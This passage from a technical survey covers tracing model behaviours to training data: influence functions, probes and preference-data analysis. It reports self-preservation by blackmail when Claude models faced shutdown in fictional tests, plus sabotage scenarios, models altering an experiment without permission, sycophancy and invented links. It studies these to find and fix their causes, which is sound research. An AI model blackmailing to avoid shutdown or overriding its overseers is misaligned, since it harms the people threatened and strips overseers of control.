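Here r is the variance due to random differences between runs, divided by the variance due to the choice of data. R is the number of retrained models that researchers average for each subset. For a small image classifier, r was 3.43, so even perfect predictions would score only 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five, the number commonly used. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and correct for it. On three tasks, their method reproduced the usual five-model score with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings.

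LDS also assumes that the effects of separate examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes four groups of data and an output that needs group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group changes nothing, but removing groups 1 and 2 together spoils the output.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many outputs. Because derivatives add up, one backward pass can trace a weighted mixture of outputs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) used 50 well-chosen mixtures to estimate the influences on 500 outputs, a tenfold saving. With 1% of the data removed, using mixtures instead of a separate pass for each output lowered the LDS from 0.91 to 0.34 for an image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.39 for a small language model. This removed most of MAGIC's advantage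 in accuracy.

### Errors from the optimiser and the learning rate

Most methods that follow the training process assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with the AdamW optimiser. AdamW averages recent gradients and scales each parameter's step according to their size, so leaving out an example also changes the size of later steps.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version of unrolling that takes AdamW into account. To test it, they left an example out of a single training step, continued training as before and measured the change in loss. These are some of the rank correlations between the estimates and the true changes:

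| Model | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for AdamW improved the estimates in every setting, but they were still poor at high learning rates. Larger steps take the parameters further from where the straight-line estimate holds, and the errors accumulate until training ends. Estimates are therefore more reliable for examples the model saw late in training than for those it saw early.

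Deng and colleagues also found a way to predict the error for each example without retraining. On small image networks, predicted and true errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. An engineer could use such predictions to decide which suspect examples to check more closely. The largest model in the study had about a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the predictions work as well on much larger models.

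### Practical tests and agreement between methods

LDS requires too many training runs for large models, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on practical tasks. No method was best on every task.

One job was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe refusals of harmful requests. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. The first three methods used Llama-3.2-1B:

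| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS (similarity of adjusted gradients) | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Similarity of the model's activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often flagged refusals as unsafe examples because the two looked alike. WildGuard, a safety classifier, was hardly affected. A classifier may therefore be the better tool if an engineer already knows what kind of text to look for, while attribution is more useful if they don't.

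Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training documents, such as Microsoft to Google, so that keyword search could not easily find the source. For a model with 8 billion parameters, gradient similarity found 62.6% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 31.3% for keyword search. But comparing the model's activations found 62.5% and takes less computation than gradient similarity.

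Different methods can do about equally well on a benchmark and still attribute an output to different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 training documents for each. The methods relied on gradients, on the model's internal activations, on vectors from a separate embedding model, or on shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

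They also checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Even this accuracy may overstate their agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each output and the weight can be negative. Two exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as perfectly predictable, even though one method would score an example as helpful and the other as harmful.

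Reading the top-ranked documents helped explain the differences. Keyword methods often picked documents because they shared a standard prompt template. Gradient methods often grouped examples by the kind of response they taught, such as refusing a request or stating when the model's knowledge ends. Agreement between two gradient methods adds little evidence because they share much of their information. Agreement between a gradient method and an embedding method is more informative, but the study did not retrain models to check which rankings were right.

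### Why estimates can disagree with retraining

Researchers found early on that influence functions can be unreliable for deep networks. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) explains why small changes to a test image can alter the influence of training images, and why the effect grows with the number of pixels. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow networks but frequent errors for deep ones such as ResNet-50, an image classifier. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the test image and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small.

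The cause of these errors is disputed. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) called the proposed explanation unclear and re-examined the measures and procedures for validating the estimates.

The derivation assumes training has reached a single best set of parameters. But training usually stops before a deep network reaches a minimum, and many sets of parameters may fit the data equally well, so the Hessian H may have no inverse. In practice, researchers replace H with G + λI, which always has an inverse. Here G is a related matrix called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and λ is a positive number called the damping.

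*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that this replacement changes what the formula estimates. The result no longer approximates retraining without the example. It approximates the effect of starting from the finished model, with parameters θ₀, and minimising:

(1/n) Σ D_i(θ, θ₀) + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

The Bregman divergence D_i measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its original output. With ε = −1/n, the minimum is a model that does worse on z but otherwise stays close to the original in its outputs and parameters. Researchers call this the proximal Bregman response.

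For the four numbers, D_i is ½(θ − 4)². With λ = 1, removing 10 means minimising:

½(θ − 4)² − ⅛(θ − 10)² + ½(θ − 4)²

The minimum is at θ ≈ 3.14. With the same damping, the influence formula predicts a change of −1.5/(1 + 1) = −0.75, which gives 3.25. This is close to 3.14 but far from 2, the result of retraining without the 10. So an influence estimate can be accurate for a small adjustment to the finished model and still be wrong for a new model trained without the example.

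*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation and used the same replacement for H on large language models. The interpretation makes the estimates easier to defend, but an engineer usually plans to correct the data and retrain. For that purpose, a high influence score is a reason to test the example, which requires a training run.

### Following a suspect example back to the code that produced it

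Suppose an influence method identifies the training example that shows an obstacle under a bright sky and is labelled "do not brake". A person may have entered the wrong label, or it may have come from a preprocessing program, which merges tables, removes duplicates and fills in missing values before training. If the program filled in every missing label with "do not brake", correcting this one example would leave the program's other errors in place.

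*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that connects influence scores with the history of the data. As the preprocessing program runs, PROXAI records how each dataset, row and value is produced, and stores this history as a graph. When a prediction looks wrong, the system uses influence functions or TracIn to list the training examples that affected the prediction most. It can also use SHAP, the tool based on Shapley values, to rank the columns of a table by importance. The engineer can then follow a suspicious row or column back through the graph to the operations that created or changed it, and read their code.

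The full history in the graph is too large to search by hand, so an engineer uses influence scores to choose which rows to trace. If the scores are wrong, the engineer may trace the history of a row that didn't cause the output. The method also needs records from when the data was prepared, which an engineer may not have for an older model.

With those records, an engineer may be able to trace the wrong label to a line of preprocessing code. The engineer can debug that code with breakpoints and slicing, like any other program, then correct it and rebuild the dataset. Rebuilding also repairs any other rows that the same line damaged, including those that no influence method identified.

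## Tracing a recurring behaviour to groups of training data

Most attribution methods start from one output, such as the assistant's answer of 14 days. But many failures are recurring behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or adding invented links to answers. Attribution for a single instance may reflect details unrelated to the behaviour. For example, if the assistant agrees with a customer who has miscounted the days since a purchase, the highest-ranked training examples may be about returns rather than about agreeing with users.

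To explain a recurring behaviour, an engineer needs a target that captures what many instances of it have in common. The cause may also be spread over thousands of training examples, each with a small effect. In that case, it is more useful to identify a group of examples, such as those from one stage of training, one dataset, or all the responses from one source.

### Finding the stage of training

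Developers usually train a language model in stages. The main phase uses general text. The model then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses that the model writes itself.

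If the developer saved a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters) after each stage, an engineer can run the same test on each one, much as in bisection. Blank, Ying and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%. Reinforcement learning made little further difference.

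They then retrained the model on separate parts of the DPO data. In one part of 125,000 pairs, a large Qwen model had written every accepted response and a small one had written every rejected response. Training on this part alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing its labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. The large Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo learned this difference from pairs that contained no obvious examples of it. The fault therefore came from the choice of source models, and removing individual suspicious pairs had little effect.

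Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared, but later training can strengthen or weaken the effect of an earlier stage. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and an early stage raises it from 0 to 2. A later stage takes one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(θ − 4)² with a learning rate of 0.5, which raises θ to 3. Without the early stage, the same step would have raised θ from 0 to 2. The early stage therefore changed the final parameter by 1, although the checkpoints before and after it differ by 2.

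*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates this kind of effect without retraining. Its method follows the change from each training step through all later steps, as unrolling methods do for single examples, and adds up the effects of the steps in a stage. The method identified stages that had introduced spurious correlations into image classifiers and toxic-text detectors. The formulas assume gradient descent with momentum, so they would need adapting for AdamW.

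A developer can also prepare, before training, to trace a model's answers to their source. In *DEBUGLM* (March 2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters to tag their answers with the source dataset. They trained the models on each example in its normal form and in a debug form, which had a special marker before the prompt and a dataset tag after the response. When an engineer later adds the marker to a prompt, the model produces an answer followed by a tag.

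Four of the datasets were used for supervised fine-tuning and the fifth for reinforcement learning. On new questions from all five, the tags were right about 96% of the time on average. A separate classifier that read the finished responses did slightly better, at about 98%. The tags were more useful when the models could answer only with a single letter, because that left almost nothing for other methods to compare with the training data.

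This test was fairly easy because the datasets covered different subjects and only one belonged to the later stage. It also checked only whether the tag matched the dataset a question came from, not whether removing that dataset would change the answer. The method can't be applied to a finished model, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources.

The search is harder to narrow further when a behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that attribution could identify the important training steps at 4.1 to 4.9 times the rate of chance, but could not identify the individual responses that carried the behaviour. A control measure that ignored the behaviour and used only the size of the gradients did about as well.

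### Ranking preference pairs with a probe

Preference data is easier to search because each pair already contrasts two responses. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compare these contrasts with a change in the model's behaviour. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if the user attached a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, and the SFT checkpoint refused them either way. Of 8,000 test prompts written by a language model, 150 produced exactly this pattern.

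For each of the 150 prompts, the researchers ran the SFT checkpoint's refusal and the DPO checkpoint's harmful answer through the SFT checkpoint, and averaged the layer 20 activations over the tokens of each response. They subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's average to get a vector for the change in behaviour. The mean of the 150 vectors was their probe, a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour. Averaging across prompts reduces the influence of each prompt's subject.

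Steering the SFT checkpoint with the probe made the model comply with more harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was attached. This check showed that the probe's direction captured the specific failure and not just a general willingness to comply.

They also computed a vector for each of the 378,000 preference pairs by subtracting the rejected response's average activations from the accepted response's. Cosine similarity then measures how closely a pair's vector d points in the same direction as the probe p:

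similarity = (p·d) / (‖p‖ ‖d‖)

With a probe of (2, 1), three pairs might score as follows:

| Accepted minus rejected | Similarity | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1 | The observed change |
| (1, −2) | 0 | Something unrelated |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | The opposite of the observed change |

Swapping the labels in the first pair would turn its vector into (−4, −2) and its score into −1.

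In the real data, the scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern. GPT-4o had produced the labels by grading the responses with a rubric, so it had probably graded many of the highest-ranked pairs incorrectly.

The researchers tested the ranking by editing the data and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured the behaviour on 120 prompts from real conversations:

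| Change to the data | Reduction in the behaviour | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals and a small loss in mathematics |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

The 84% is not directly comparable with the other results. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would have removed about 37% of the pairs (roughly 139,000). Several ranking methods each produced a set of four models to drop, and the best set came from a variant of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 vectors instead of by their average.

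The researchers compared the probe with a language model that rated how toxic each response was, and with LESS, the method based on gradient similarity. The probe worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when they removed the fewest. An engineer who can delete only a few examples might therefore prefer one of those two.

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The $30 excludes the work of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 100 responses from each checkpoint to each of the 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the language model needed none of this preparation.

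An engineer may not know which behaviour to look for, so Xiao and Aranguri also compared random test prompts with random preference pairs and grouped those with similar patterns of scores. One group showed that DPO had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They don't claim that the grouping alone would have uncovered the role of formatting instructions.

*Where do LLM values come from* objects more broadly that a ranking cannot explain why the examples that taught the opposite behaviour failed to outweigh the rest, because every behaviour has a highest-ranked example and a lowest-ranked one. Retraining shows that the top pairs in OLMo 2's data mattered, but it does not answer that question.

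### Replacing the test output with a concept

Influence functions can use a similar target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a test output with the strength of a concept inside the model. The work came from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and its partners. If v is the concept's direction and a(x) is the model's activations for a test input x, the concept's strength is v·a(x). The influence of a training example z is then:

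influence = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H and ∇L(z) are the same as in the standard formula, so the result estimates how the concept's strength would change if the example had slightly more weight.

One example shows why the target matters. A model fine-tuned on a mixture of normal and extreme opinions gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the target was a direction for malicious behaviour, the top groups were about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, and came mostly from the extreme half of the data.

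Concept Influence still needs gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that leaving these out gives two much simpler methods. Projection Difference measures how much more strongly a training response expresses the concept than the response the model would already give. Vector Filter measures only how strongly the training response expresses the concept.

Suppose a training response and the model's own response both score 3 for the concept. Training on that response would teach the model little about the concept. A second training response scores 2, while the model's own scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first training response higher, while Projection Difference ranks the second higher. The probe method for OLMo 2 is closely related to Projection Difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

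The simpler methods are also much faster. These are the times for 1,000 training examples, without the time needed to approximate the Hessian:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Standard influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, removed the examples that ranked highest for malicious behaviour, and retrained. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave a malice score of about 1%, while training only on its most influential examples gave about 10%.

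The fast methods did well when the bad training data resembled the behaviour under test, as with extreme opinions. On the mathematics mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data and the behaviour are very different, and probes when they are similar.

On a real collection of conversations, Vector Filter was the best method. Training Qwen2-7B on the full collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. Most of the collection was harmless to begin with, so this result is stronger evidence that the method can choose good training data than that it can find the cause of a serious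 failure.

A target can also combine many graded outputs without using a concept direction. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a language model grade them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. This largely cancelled out whatever the high- and low-graded answers had in common, as in OpenAI's comparison of good and bad responses.

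The most influential examples differed between models. Scores computed on one model could be used to filter data for others, but filtering was most effective on the model that had produced the scores. An engineer who has traced a habit in one model should therefore repeat the calculation before editing another model's data. On a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, which ranks examples by their influence. Even so, filtering with WildGuard worked no better than filtering with EK-FAC.

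### Predicting what preference data will teach

The methods so far start from a behaviour someone has noticed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes a way to search preference data for such behaviours before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method.

One method is to run every prompt and response through the model as it is before preference training, and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active. The next step is to group features that tend to occur together and look for groups that are more common in accepted responses than in rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) should strengthen the features in these groups and weaken those that are more common in rejected responses.

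The difference may depend on the kind of prompt, so the method compares each kind with the rest of the data:

score = average difference for this kind of prompt − average difference elsewhere

Suppose praise for the user is 30 percentage points more common in accepted than in rejected responses to speculative physics questions, but only 5 points more common elsewhere. The score is then 25 points. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data removes general effects, such as accepted responses being longer. Another version of the method groups pairs by the subject of their responses, which makes it better at finding patterns across the whole dataset.

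Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, the public dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train OLMo 3, and comparing the model's responses before and after. The R² between predicted and actual changes, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.9 when they grouped the data by response and 0.58 when they grouped it by prompt. The second figure was lower partly because many kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, so both figures may overstate how well the method predicts behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

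The most serious finding was that some pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, often when the request was framed as fiction. Models, including OLMo 3 7B, complied with more harmful requests after DPO on Dolci. The researchers could trace this to individual pairs because the data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes are all public, according to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026).

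The most reliable repair changed the reward that DPO implicitly gives each response. If r is the original reward and s measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted concept, the new reward is:

r′ = r − λs

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards a concept instead, which let the researchers also strengthen refusals of harmful requests while keeping most of the improvement in general abilities from DPO.

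The search also found four habits that nobody would have thought to test for. The trained model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions. It included more links in answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented. It became more inclined to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It also recognised which benchmark a test question came from. The best repair reduced all four habits on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. Removing the fan fiction from the DPO data did not fully eliminate that habit, possibly because the earlier fine-tuning data contained many more examples.

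To test the repairs on a known fault, the researchers planted mentions of goblins in the responses to 5% of the prompts. The trained model brought up goblins in about half its responses, and the repairs greatly reduced these mentions. Goodfire says its method could also identify the goblin data. But the repairs in the paper used a direction built from separate examples of the planted trait, so the result is better evidence that engineers can suppress a known habit than that they can discover an unknown one.

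The results also depend on how researchers measure a behaviour. Scores on Goodfire's tests of general sycophancy hardly changed after DPO, which suggested that the problem was limited to unusual subjects such as physics. Blank and colleagues found a large increase with much of the same data, but they measured whether the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. A forecast that one kind of sycophancy will stay the same may therefore be of little use for predicting another.

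In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict broader changes in a model's values, meaning the considerations it favours when a question has no single right answer. They compared the activation differences in OLMo 3's preference pairs with directions for different values. Their predictions of how DPO would change the model's values, made without training it, had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

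*Where do LLM values come from* tests similar predictions on more models and calls the results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rise and fall with the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a method that predicts only whether refusals will increase can appear to predict dozens of values. However, activations predicted better than ordinary text similarity on a dataset of faulty code. The text gave no hint that training on it would weaken some safety-related values, while the activations predicted the changes moderately well.

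Using only 1% of each dataset gave similar predictions. The influence on a model's values therefore seems to be spread throughout the data, so an engineer may not find a small group of examples to remove.

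## Three investigations that led back to training

Investigators can also trace a recurring behaviour to training without ranking the training data automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic each did this in 2026, mainly by counting, comparing and retraining. An earlier exercise at Anthropic tested whether teams could find a cause their colleagues had planted.

### OpenAI's goblins

The goblins that Goodfire planted have a real counterpart. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the chatbot's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

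No test had failed and no measurement during training had changed suddenly, so there was no obvious change to undo. The company was not especially worried until GPT-5.4 began using the words even more. The company then found that they were especially common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

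There were at least three possible explanations, and each led to a different expectation:

| Possible explanation | Expected result | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| The word had become popular online | Mentions spread fairly evenly across personalities | Two-thirds of mentions came from Nerdy |
| The Nerdy prompt invited such language | The habit appears only with that prompt | Mentions also rose without the prompt |
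| Training rewarded such language | Some reward favours responses that contain the words | The Nerdy reward did so in 76.2% of the datasets |

To check the rewards, the team used Codex to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. Comparing responses across different tasks could have been misleading, since some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, naturally call for goblins. One reward, which the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses with creatures.

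This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain the goblins in other conversations. The team tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might have tripled from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

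Reusing the model's own responses can strengthen such a habit. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded phrase more common. Developers then use some of the resulting responses for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the phrase again by imitation. The company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

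GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had retired the personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions in GPT-5.4 but could not remove what GPT-5.5 was learning. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. As a stopgap, it instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

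Strong evidence points to the reward as a cause, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without it while keeping everything else the same. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt would also occur if a second cause affected both conditions. One possible second cause is the reused responses in the fine-tuning data, and the published figures do not separate their effect from the reward's. Because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together, it would be unclear which change mattered more even if the problem disappeared completely.

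The figures are also relative. A 175% rise could be from 4 responses in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 1,000 to 11, and only the second would be easy for a user to notice. There is little public evidence on whether the repair lasted. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 1, 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

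### Blackmail in Anthropic's test scenarios

Anthropic's investigation began with a more serious behaviour, blackmail, which appeared in fictional tests. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that the company plans to shut it down and that Kyle, the employee who could stop the shutdown, is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal such an affair, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

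*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a longer technical account, sets out three possible explanations. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Blackmail might have been a side effect of training meant to improve the model's abilities. Or the model might have learned it during pretraining, the main phase on general text, and the safety training might have failed to correct it. This failure was plausible because almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and left it to act alone.

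If the safety training encouraged the behaviour, more training should have made the problem worse. The researchers ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly before levelling off. This counts against the first explanation and is consistent with a gap in the training.

They also changed the AI's name in a related scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and under another name it seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AI characters in general.

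To test the role of pretraining more directly, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model, which has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs. They then fine-tuned it on general chats and compared it with a model given the same fine-tuning but no stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

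Finally, the researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had first received extra training on good behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead, and even the basic version improved. Kutasov and colleagues took this as evidence against the first two explanations. But the reinforcement learning used only tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of training meant to improve a model's abilities. A more direct test would be to train the model with and without the suspected tasks. They recommend this kind of comparison in their general debugging advice, but do not report one for the second explanation.

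Other research makes that explanation more plausible. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on artificial examples of tool use. Even harmless examples raised the rate of misbehaviour to 15.5% in one case. Most of the misbehaviour was leaking information, and blackmail stayed below 3%. The experiment used a different model and different data, so it does not explain Claude's blackmail, but it shows that ordinary-looking fine-tuning can make this type of behaviour more common.

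### Comparing repairs for blackmail

The obvious repair was to train Claude on examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios. The researchers generated about 10,000 such examples and kept only those in which the model behaved well. They then tried adding instructions that made the model discuss its values while it wrote the examples, and deleted the instructions before training on the results. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 in three tests, which offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

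| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples with reasons worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone, even when the datasets were the same size. The advice examples used far less text. They also resembled the tests less closely, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

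In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

An engineer also has to check that a repair works beyond the test that revealed the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in these tests.

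Newer models still fail in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done. The researchers looked for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates do not indicate how often models behave this way in normal use.

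### Whether the repair proves the cause

In the braking network, removing h2 from the decision made the car brake, although the original cause was a wrong label. Likewise, the success of Anthropic's stories and documents is weak evidence about what caused the blackmail, because the researchers added good examples to the training but never removed the texts they suspected.

The company was nevertheless more specific in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes it as saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

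*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an online critique, questions this claim. Hyperstition here is the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps make AI dangerous. In the discussion that followed, the critic offered two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have learned from stories about people, such as a disgruntled employee who blackmails a manager, and followed the heavy hints in the test scenario. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, a large number of positive stories could have overwhelmed the original cause. A defender replied, fairly it seems, that the experiments were useful evidence that pretraining mattered, though not conclusive evidence about stories of evil AI.

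Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran an experiment closer to the missing one. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same general text, and then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios:

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
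|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced bad choices, which is direct evidence that this text contributed to them. But the filter removed all kinds of discussion of AI, not just stories about evil machines, so the experiment does not show whether the stories in particular had an effect. The filtered model still made many bad choices, so such text is unlikely to be the only cause.

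Adding good examples helped much more than removing the suspected text. In the first group of scenarios, removing the text lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, while adding examples lowered it by 36. Most of the benefit of the added documents therefore seems to have come from teaching the model something new rather than cancelling the effect of the existing text. An engineer who used the 36-point drop to estimate how much the harmful stories contributed to the fault would have overestimated their role.

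The models were small, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Fine-tuning also complicated the results, because afterwards the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on the unchanged text.

### Searching for a planted objective

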